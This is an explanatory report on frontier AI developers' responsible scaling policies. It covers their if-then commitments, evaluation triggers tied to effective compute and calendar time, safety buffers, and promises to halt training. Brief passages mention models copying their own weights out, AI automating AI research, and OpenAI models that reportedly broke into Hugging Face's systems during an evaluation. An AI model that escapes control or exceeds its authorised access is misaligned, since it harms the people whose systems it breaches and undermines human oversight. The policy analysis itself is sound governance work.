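# Responsible scaling policies: what they commit AI developers to, and how their wording governs evaluation before and after release

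## What a responsible scaling policy is and how its promises are built

A responsible scaling policy is a document in which an AI developer states when it will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. The policies cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, attacks critical infrastructure or automates AI research. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. All of these policies began as voluntary promises, but some laws now require large developers to publish one and follow it.

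### The if-then structure

A typical policy centres on a conditional promise. The developer names a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability, and the safeguards that must be in place if a model reaches it. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do with it, and protecting its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, from theft.

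OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) gives a clear example, reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that tests frontier models. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have suitable security controls while it develops the model, and safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys it. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The safeguards must then be in place during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model.

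A developer can keep a promise of this form either by having the safeguards ready or by stopping short of the step that requires them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an early account of its policy, Anthropic said that perhaps the most notable part was its promise to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic loosened that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

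Nobody can directly observe whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which weakens the condition. A developer has to run a capability evaluation, and the result depends on when the test takes place and how much effort the testers put into bringing out the model's full ability (known as elicitation). In practice, "if the model can do this" becomes "if our tests show that the model can do this", so a dangerous model that nobody has tested triggers no safeguards. A policy's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on its clauses about evaluation.

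### Origin and spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September 2023 after consulting several parties. According to METR, a good policy has five components: limits (which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe), protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Anthropic (2023) had announced the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September.

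METR argued that people who disagree about the risks of AI could still agree on responsible scaling policies. Someone who wants a moratorium on AI development and someone who thinks the worry is premature could both accept a rule that developers halt if tests find dangerous capabilities and continue if they do not. METR acknowledged that this argument depends on accurate tests, and it called the science of such tests very new. It also recognized that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, so it proposed an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer could keep scaling because of the danger from rivals, provided that it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient in any case and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

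Governments took up the idea quickly. In October 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended setting thresholds in advance, with specific mitigations for each. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework before the end of that year, and Google DeepMind had its own framework by the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. At the summit, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* stressed that the signatories included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

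By December 2025, twelve developers had published a policy: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six signatories had published none, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

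The twelve documents differ a good deal in what they contain. METR checked each for nine elements:

| Element | Policies that include it | Policies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
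| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Procedure for updating the policy | 12 | none |

Three of the twelve frameworks thus have no capability threshold to trigger a safeguard. Only seven combine thresholds, a timetable for evaluations and conditions for halting development. METR reviewed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. Including an element also doesn't guarantee its quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and calculated that a company with the best current practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median. It criticized vague commitments because they make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. Five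 of the largest developers have since published fuller versions, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

### The stages of a model's life

A promise attaches to a moment, and a model passes through several stages at which it can do harm.

- **Training** is the large initial run in which the model acquires most of its knowledge. Its weights exist from the start of the run, so theft is possible long before anyone uses the model.
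- **Post-training** covers the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. These can add abilities, or make existing ones easier to use.
- **Internal deployment** begins when the company's own staff or automated systems start to work with the model. A model may stay at this stage for months, and some never leave it.
- **External deployment**, or release, makes the model available to people outside the company.
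- **Continued use** is everything after release, when customers connect the model to new tools and find new ways to prompt it.

The stages overlap, since a company may use a model internally while still fine-tuning it, but they require different safeguards. In METR's 2023 example of a model that could assist with bioweapons, the developer needs strong information security before it can safely build the model, and usage restrictions and monitoring before it deploys the model, even to its own staff. A developer that tested for this capability only just before release would be too late to have the security in place before building the model.

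Restraint at one stage also does not imply restraint at the others. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in general release restricts only external deployment. A reader has to look for separate wording to learn whether a company also restrains training and internal use.

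### Why the timing of a test matters

A test can prevent harm only if it comes before the harm and leaves enough time to act on the result. If thieves copy a model's weights during training, the developer can at best learn from a pre-release evaluation what was stolen. Developers can estimate a model's ability before training from the computing power and data they plan to use, but Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that such estimates are inexact and that surprises happen. He concludes that companies should monitor capabilities and risks during training.

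Evaluation results also go out of date. METR's definition of scaling includes larger training runs as well as better tools, prompts and fine-tuning, any of which can make a finished model more capable. An evaluation done at release covers the model only with the tools and techniques used at the time, so some policies require the developer to test again after a set interval.

Testing earlier and more often has drawbacks. A partly trained model may fail a task that the finished model does easily, and rushed testers may not elicit everything a model can do. Anthropic lengthened its test interval in October 2024, saying it wanted to avoid rushed elicitation. A developer can also build in a buffer, so that tests trigger a warning while the model is still some way below the threshold. A wide buffer causes false alarms, but the developer may have no time to prepare safeguards if the buffer is too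 narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that published frameworks differ on points including evaluation frequency and buffer size.

In November 2026 the public learned that a developer might have crossed a threshold in July. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside check on one part of the company's periodic public risk assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article by Zinner (2026), reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had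 now met the doubling threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. Using a forecast can prevent a late declaration, but it also makes the declaration harder for outsiders to check, because it rests on the company's judgement of its own prospects.

### Five questions for reading a promise

Since so much depends on when a duty begins and ends, it helps to put the same questions to every clause:

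1. What triggers the duty? It may be a date, an amount of computing power, a test result or a planned release.
2. Which models does it cover?
3. When does the deadline fall?
4. Who decides whether the condition holds?
5. What must the developer do next?

The verb shows how firmly the developer is committed. "Will" states an obligation, "expect to" describes a plan the developer can change without breaking its word, and "may" leaves the choice open. Adding "as appropriate" lets the developer decide what the promise requires. The policies in METR's collection vary in how firmly they commit the developer. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk. xAI's policy outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Amazon's development team "will apply appropriate safeguards", which commits the team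 to applying safeguards but leaves open which ones are appropriate.

Some developers defend loose wording. Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, found several small departures from the letter of the text, and concluded that it needed more flexibility. Microsoft similarly defends qualitative thresholds because the science of assessing these risks is still young. But a flexible promise is difficult to break. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", partly because the company can change the contents at any time. Even a commitment worded with "will" can change in the next version, since all twelve policies provide for their own revision. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, five of them from 2026.

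Under the first of the Seoul commitments, signatories "will" assess the risks of their frontier models or systems "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or ...".

This clause takes effect when a model reaches a stage, either deployment or training, and does not depend on a test result or an amount of computing power. It covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", a standard that rises as models improve. Read literally, the clause stops covering a widely used model once newer models overtake it, even though that model has become no safer.

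The commitments call for risk assessment before deployment without qualification, but before and during training only "as appropriate", with no date or interval. A company that released a frontier model without any risk assessment would plainly have broken its commitment. If it trained a model for months without one, it could answer that it had not thought an assessment appropriate. The commitments don't define "deploying", so it is unclear whether use by a company's own staff counts. They cover the time after release only under the general word "lifecycle".

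The company makes the decision. It "should" consider results from outside evaluators and governments, but again only "as appropriate". Three clauses later, the companies undertake to set out processes under which they "further develop and deploy" a model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. If no mitigation can keep the risk below those thresholds, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all.

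That later clause complicates the reading of the first. A company can hardly make further development conditional on the level of risk unless it assesses the risk during development, and Belfield connects the two clauses in this way when he argues for monitoring during training. On this reading, the later clause restores the duty that "as appropriate" softens. However, the Seoul text lets each company set, in its own policy, how often it must assess risk during a training run and what should prompt an assessment.

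## Evaluation during training: compute and calendar triggers

By the time of the Seoul summit, three developers had published figures for how often they would test a model during training. Anthropic promised a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI (2023) promised one after any increase of more than twofold, and Google DeepMind (2024) aimed for one after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set an interval in months. Anthropic kept fixed figures in its policy until February 2026.

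### How a compute trigger works

The number of calculations in a training run is a poor guide to a model's ability when methods are improving, because a better algorithm can produce a stronger model with the same computation. Effective compute corrects for this. In version 1.0 of its policy (September 2023), Anthropic defined it as roughly the computation needed to train the model without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. If a developer doubles its computation and adopts a method that reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, the new model has six times the effective compute of the old one.

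Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so a developer has to infer it from performance. It can plot its older models' performance against the computation each one used, test the new model, and find the point on the curve with the same performance. That point shows how much computation the older methods would have needed to match the new model. Dividing it by the figure for the last evaluated model gives the multiple that determines whether the trigger is met.

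The result depends on the choice of test. Anthropic first suggested cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets, in areas such as coding and science, that were closer to the dangers it was worried about. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, said that any estimate inferred from benchmarks is noisy.

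A compute trigger can take effect in the middle of a training run, and developers reach it sooner when progress speeds up. Its weakness is that it can miss improvements made after pretraining. Version 2.0 measures effective compute on the pretrained model, so a company could spend months on reinforcement learning, better prompts and new tools without registering any increase. Anthropic explained that it counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. Calendar time is a crude substitute, since three months of intense work count the same as three idle months.

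### The early clauses

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and placed the company's own models at ASL-2. "During model training and fine-tuning", the company "will conduct an evaluation" for the next level's capabilities both "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training" and "every 3 months to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements".

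The clause in the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the smallest multiple but a looser structure. OpenAI promised to test "as often as needed" to detect any non-trivial change in ability before, during and after training, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". OpenAI judges which changes are non-trivial, but the 2x figure sets a minimum for how often it tests. The clause sets no interval in months.

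Google DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute" and "for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". "Aiming to" is weaker than "will", and the company expected to have the framework in operation only by early 2025. The time trigger counts months of progress, which may not match calendar months if fine-tuning pauses.

| Policy | Compute trigger | Time trigger | Wording |
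|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | 4x | 3 months | "will conduct" |
| OpenAI beta, December 2023 | more than 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | none | "will be running" |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | "aiming to evaluate" |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 4x | 6 months of accumulated improvements | "will routinely test" |

### How often a compute trigger comes round

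Converting a compute multiple into a time interval requires an assumed growth rate. If a developer's training compute grows 5x a year and its algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, its effective compute grows 15x a year. With steady growth, the number of months needed for a k-fold increase is 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(g), where g is the yearly growth factor. For g = 15, the 2x, 4x and 6x triggers occur about every 3.1, 6.1 and 7.9 months, respectively.

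These intervals are sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress, which is much harder to measure than computation. If algorithms improve 6x a year instead of 3x, the 4x trigger is reached every 4.9 months. Anthropic's estimates for 2018 to 2024, which the Effective Altruism Forum post quotes from version 2.0, were 4.2x a year from computation, 2.8x from algorithms and a further 3x from post-training, though the company described the last figure as informal.

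| Yearly growth assumed | Combined | 2x trigger | 4x trigger | 6x trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation 4.2x, algorithms 2.8x | 11.8x | 3.4 months | 6.7 months | 8.7 months |
| Computation 5x, algorithms 3x | 15x | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| Computation 5x, algorithms 6x | 30x | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 6.3 months |
| Computation 4.2x, algorithms 2.8x, post-training 3x | 35x | 2.3 months | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |

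Anthropic estimates that a 4x increase takes 6.7 months without counting post-training and 4.7 months counting it. A developer that ignored post-training would therefore test about two months later than one that counted it. The calendar trigger was meant to cover this difference.

The table describes average growth from one model to the next. Within a single run, effective compute can rise much faster. For example, a 100-day run at constant speed might end with 16 times the effective compute of the last evaluated model. If effective compute rises in proportion to the computation spent, the run passes 4x on day 25 and reaches 16x on day 100. Anthropic's first policy would require an evaluation on both dates. A run that ended at 3x would need an evaluation only if the calendar trigger required one.

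### The safety buffer

A buffer has to be wide enough to cover what a model gains between two tests. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic aimed for a 6x gap in effective compute between the warning level and the level of ability that worried it, deliberately larger than the 4x interval between tests.

In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test. By the next test, its effective compute has grown 4x and would still have to grow by a further factor of 1.5 to reach the level of real concern. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could safely continue while the evaluators worked.

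At 15x growth a year, an increase by a factor of 1.5 takes about 1.8 months. In the 100-day run above, it takes about 12 days, ending halfway through day 38, when the run passes 6x. Anthropic later wrote that a full assessment should ideally take about a month. A 6x buffer could therefore leave enough time when progress is gradual across several models, but too little when a single run makes a large jump.

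Partly trained models are also harder to test, and Anthropic acknowledged that their performance may not improve in line with the compute used to train them. It committed to fine-tuning such models before testing them, and relied on the buffer to reduce the remaining risk that a model would pass the threshold during training.

Google DeepMind used the same reasoning but committed only to an "adequate" buffer, without giving its size. Its early warning evaluations had a "pass" condition, which was meant to flag that a model might reach a threshold before the next round. With 6x between rounds, the buffer would have to exceed 6x to leave any time for testing.

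### Whether the three-month duty covered finished models

Suppose Anthropic finished fine-tuning a model in January, released it in February and did not change its weights after that. Version 1.0 does not make clear whether the company had to test the model again in April.

Read narrowly, the clause requires evaluation only during training and fine-tuning. It opens with "During model training and fine-tuning", and those words govern both the compute trigger and the calendar trigger. The policy's summary table likewise requires evaluation for ASL-3 warning signs "when training". Anthropic also wrote in the introduction that the commitments mainly concerned future, more powerful versions of Claude and did not alter current uses. This is weaker evidence for the narrow reading, because it concerns the products on sale in September 2023 and leaves open how the policy would treat models released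 later.

The broad reading relies on the stated purpose of the three-month test, "to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". Tools can improve while a model's weights stay the same. Anthropic's definition of an ASL-3 model also supports this reading. A model qualified if it already had the dangerous ability or could gain it through post-training techniques costing less than 1% of the total training cost. The definition covered the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, including tool use, prompt engineering and scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task in steps). A finished model could therefore become an ASL-3 model without any retraining, and the company might not notice unless it tested again. Anthropic also usually has some model in training, so "during" might refer to a period in the company's work rather than a stage in each model's development.

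One of the response rules gives some support to both readings. If it "becomes apparent" that testers underestimated a deployed model and that it can pass the evaluations, Anthropic must halt deployment to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. This shows that the policy continued to apply after release, but "becomes apparent" would be an odd way to describe the result of a scheduled test.

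Readers at the time did not agree on the scope either. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* asked whether the company would test during training if three months passed before a 4x increase, or whether the three-month condition applied only after training. The commenter found it plausible that the duty covered finished models but was less sure that it covered models in training. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's policy with UK government guidance. It called the policy's monitoring during training "decently strong" but found that its monitoring after deployment went no further than automated vulnerability detection. This fits the narrow reading better, because testing released models every three months would have been another kind of monitoring.

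The broad reading fits the clause's purpose better. Still, a company that stopped testing a finished model could cite the clause's first five words in its defense. In October 2024 Anthropic called the definition of the evaluation interval ambiguous, but did not specify what the ambiguity was.

### The 2024 self-review

Anthropic made that admission in a review of its first year under the policy, published alongside version 2.0. The company judged that each of its four departures from the policy posed minimal risk.

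Anthropic's most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said that its teams used the extra time to refine their elicitation, which produced better evaluations. The delay was trivial, but Anthropic could report it exactly only because the policy set a numerical deadline.

The missing elicitation techniques matter more than the timing, because a punctual test can still miss a dangerous ability if testers leave out methods that an ordinary user might try. Some evaluations had lacked basic methods such as best-of-N, where testers generate several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic said that an internal report had disclosed the gaps and that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling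 Policy* disputes this, quoting an earlier evaluation report in which Anthropic expected that it had "substantially under-elicited capabilities from the model". It accepts, however, that better elicitation would probably not have taken the models over a threshold.

Anthropic had also replaced the tasks in its autonomy evaluation. Under version 1.0, a model counted as showing early signs of autonomous self-replication if it had a 50% aggregate success rate on tasks listed in an appendix, so changing the tasks arguably changed the threshold. Anthropic conceded that its policy could be read as requiring a formal update for this change, but considered the new tasks a stronger test of that ability. The forum critic at first disputed this account, then withdrew the criticism as mistaken.

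The remaining departure was that, in one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the 6x safety buffer. It said it could not confidently predict a buffer with current techniques, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It thought this acceptable while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The problem extends beyond that domain because the buffer justified waiting for a 4x increase between tests. Nobody can tell whether testing at every 4x increase is frequent enough without knowing whether a warning comes 6x or 2x before the danger.

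### Why Anthropic moved to six months

Version 2.0 kept the 4x figure and doubled the calendar interval to six months. Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed elicitation. It also said in its changelog that the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. The missing techniques noted in the self-review partly support this argument, since they show that testing every three months had not guaranteed good tests.

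The longer interval also had a drawback, because a model could improve more between tests. If post-training adds 3x a year, as Anthropic estimated, it adds about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. If pretraining also grows by just under 4x in that time, and the two effects multiply, a model could improve by up to 5.3x between tests on the old schedule and 6.9x on the new one. Only the old figure is within a 6x buffer. Anthropic removed the 6x requirement in the same revision, saying that the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise figure, and replaced it with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect the results.

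The forum critic accepted a six-month interval for now but expected it to become uncomfortable as models became more dangerous and progress accelerated. At that point, a company that had tested within the last six months could still release a final model that nobody had evaluated. The critic acknowledged that requiring tests of the final model would delay releases and give companies a reason to rush them.

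### Preliminary and comprehensive assessments

Version 2.0 also changed what the triggers led to. Anthropic would first make a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if it had an increase of "4x or more in Effective Compute", or if six months' worth of "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could still order it.

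Because each model is compared with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, small improvements add up. If a company released four models, each 1.5x above the one before, the fourth would pass 4x.

In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. It had to:

- identify the most likely ways in which someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe;
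- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker could not get sufficiently useful results, using versions of the model without safety training;
- forecast informally whether further training or elicitation would change the results before the next round.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Version 2.0 was therefore more cautious about uncertainty than a test with a fixed pass mark. But Anthropic no longer specified the tests in advance. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case was good enough.

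The timing also became less definite. Anthropic would "routinely" test its models and make preliminary assessments of "both new and existing models, as needed". The mention of existing models meant that the process could cover a finished model, but "as needed" left the company to decide when. The six-month condition governed what Anthropic should conclude once it assessed a model, but the policy set no date by which an assessment had to happen. For this reason the forum critic called "routinely" problematic and wanted a commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The deadline for finishing was not firm either, since testing and the resulting decision "should ideally" be complete within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable.

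Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept both triggers and the same qualifications. They remained in force until version 3.0 replaced them on 24 February 2026.

### From fixed intervals to judgement

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current text, took effect on 8 July and has neither a 4x trigger nor a six-month one. Under this version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It publishes an additional analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed publicly. It also has 30 days to publish one if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed.

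"Significantly more capable" resembles the "notably more capable" of version 2.0, but Anthropic no longer attaches a number to it. Whether Risk Reports cover internal models also depends on the company's judgement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, noted that version 3.0's Risk Reports covered these models only when Anthropic determined that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

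All of these duties apply to models that Anthropic has deployed, publicly or internally. The policy requires evaluation results for the models in a Risk Report, but it does not require a test at any set point in a training run. Anthropic can still run such tests, and may do so often. Training a model for four months without a test would not breach version 3.4. Under version 1.0, elapsed time alone would have required a test by the end of the third month, unless the duty applied only after training.

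Anthropic had originally expected to move in the other direction, suggesting in version 1.0 that greater risks might call for more frequent tests, for example at every 2x increase in effective compute. By 2026 it had concluded that it could not specify in much detail which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold, and it built its recommendations around arguments for safety. There is a reasonable case for this change, because the self-review had shown that the company could meet a deadline with a weak test and could not verify its own buffer. But an outsider could in principle check a 4x or three-month rule against a developer's records. To show that Anthropic had broken the present rule, the outsider would have to show that the company had determined a model was significantly more capable and then failed to act.

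The other developers' early policies allowed for judgement. OpenAI's 2x figure was part of a duty to test "as often as needed", and Google DeepMind only ever described its intervals as an aim.

Effective scaling still appears in version 3.4, in a footnote on the threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x, for a combined 9x, and says that doubling the rate would mean about 81x. The old 4x trigger would be reached every 7.6 months at 9x a year and every 3.8 months at 81x. A six-month interval would not shorten, so it would contain as much progress as a full year had before.

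## Promises to halt training when a threshold is reached

According to METR, eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had promised by December 2025 to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerged before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic narrowed its promise two months later. In August 2026, OpenAI began to suspect that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the top level of the company's framework, and it had to decide what its own promise meant.

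### What each policy requires of a model in training

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is the most bluntly worded: when a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This applies to each danger OpenAI tracks, namely biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI had no Critical standard when it published the framework, so it was promising to stop at that level until it had worked out what safe development would require.

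The halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which is much less work than building them. The framework separately requires safeguards during development, which partly closes this gap. OpenAI did not promise to publish the specification, and "further development" could mean all work on the model or only training that makes it more capable. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends measures, and the company's top leadership decides. The group aims for measures "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which fits a partial slowdown better than a halt.

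The clause also depends on someone testing the model in time. OpenAI's framework mainly governs deployments, and the company tests a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no clause requiring the company to stop training. It instead sets conditions under which a model at a critical capability level poses an acceptable risk "for further development or deployment". The condition on deployment mitigations, such as refusal training and monitoring, does not apply to further development in any domain. The condition on security for the model's weights does apply during training. Google recommends a security level for each threshold, using a scale from the research institute RAND. It recommends slightly above level 2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation,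 level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities. Google can proceed with less if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches other developers' protection of similar models.

One sensible reason to exempt training from deployment mitigations, but not from security measures, is that a model in training has no outside users to refuse or monitor, while thieves can already steal its weights. But a model can also do harm by itself, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Google's security measures, which may include isolated environments for processing untrusted input, cover part of this risk. Google notes that they also protect against a model copying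 itself out.

Anthropic used to have the broadest promise. According to its changelog, version 2.0 maintained a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 ended that commitment in February 2026. For each capability threshold, the current version 3.4 lists what Anthropic plans to do as a company and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry list is stricter. For a model that can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue strongly that even a state-backed team could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan consists of security research projects, complete logs of critical development work, alignment assessments, stronger internal testing of its safeguards and externally reviewed Risk Reports. The plan does not oblige Anthropic to stop training if it falls short of the industry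 list.

A promise to delay survives in Appendix A, which deals with competitors. It applies in two situations:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** The company has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It will then delay development and deployment "as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
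- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay as needed until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to try significantly to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

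These commitments leave two large gaps. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon therefore triggers no promised delay, whatever competitors are doing. The second gap appears when a rival with weak or unknown safeguards is close behind. Anthropic then has neither clear evidence of a lead nor strong evidence of good safeguards elsewhere, so neither promise applies. The company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

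Appendix A became practically relevant when Anthropic stated in November 2026 that it had met the doubling threshold, because the first commitment also covers models that the company "will imminently develop". Whether Anthropic has to delay now depends largely on what it believes about its competitors.

| Policy | What stops training | What allows it to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.2 | Lack of the safeguards that the model's capabilities require | Adequate safeguards |
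| Anthropic 3.4 | A highly capable model, in either of two competitive situations | A strong safety argument or loss of the lead; or parity with competitors' risk reduction |
| OpenAI version 2 | A model at the Critical level | A specified Critical standard, with sufficient safeguards during development |
| Google 3.1 | No explicit halt | Recommended security for the weights, or security that Google judges adequate |

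### The argument over Anthropic's unilateral pause

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful ones determine the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on frontier models. A pause could then leave the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

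The argument supports an exception for a developer that faces reckless rivals, but it less clearly supports making delay the exception. METR proposed an escape clause for such a case in 2023, and OpenAI has a narrower one. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A developer that is unsure about its rivals keeps its safeguards under a rule of this kind, whereas under Appendix A it keeps training.

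In Anthropic's defence, rivals have little reason to reveal their progress, so a developer that waited for rigorous confirmation might already have fallen behind. A promise that a company expects to break under pressure is also worth little. But developers will often be uncertain about their rivals' progress, and the choice of default matters most when they are.

Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint that version 3.0 was a plan rather than a set of commitments applies most strongly to the pause. Anthropic calls the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety improvements, "not hard commitments". It hopes that publicly grading itself on them will put pressure on its teams, as it believes its earlier policy did. But under the earlier policy, a missing safeguard could delay a new model, whereas Anthropic responds to a missed roadmap goal by explaining it in a Risk Report.

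Version 3.1 partly answered this criticism by making clear that Anthropic could pause in situations outside Appendix A. The company now says it would "strongly consider" doing so to improve its models' safety. Other parts of the policy are binding. If Anthropic's case for moving forward depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the Risk Report. This makes it harder for the chief executive to justify moving forward by rivals' behaviour alone, but it does not oblige anyone to refuse.

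GovAI's point about which internal models the Risk Reports cover also matters for the pause. Anthropic's main replacement for its old pause rule is a duty to explain itself in these reports, and that duty doesn't cover a model the reports leave out. Version 3.4 fixes this only for internal models that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, by requiring the reports to include them.

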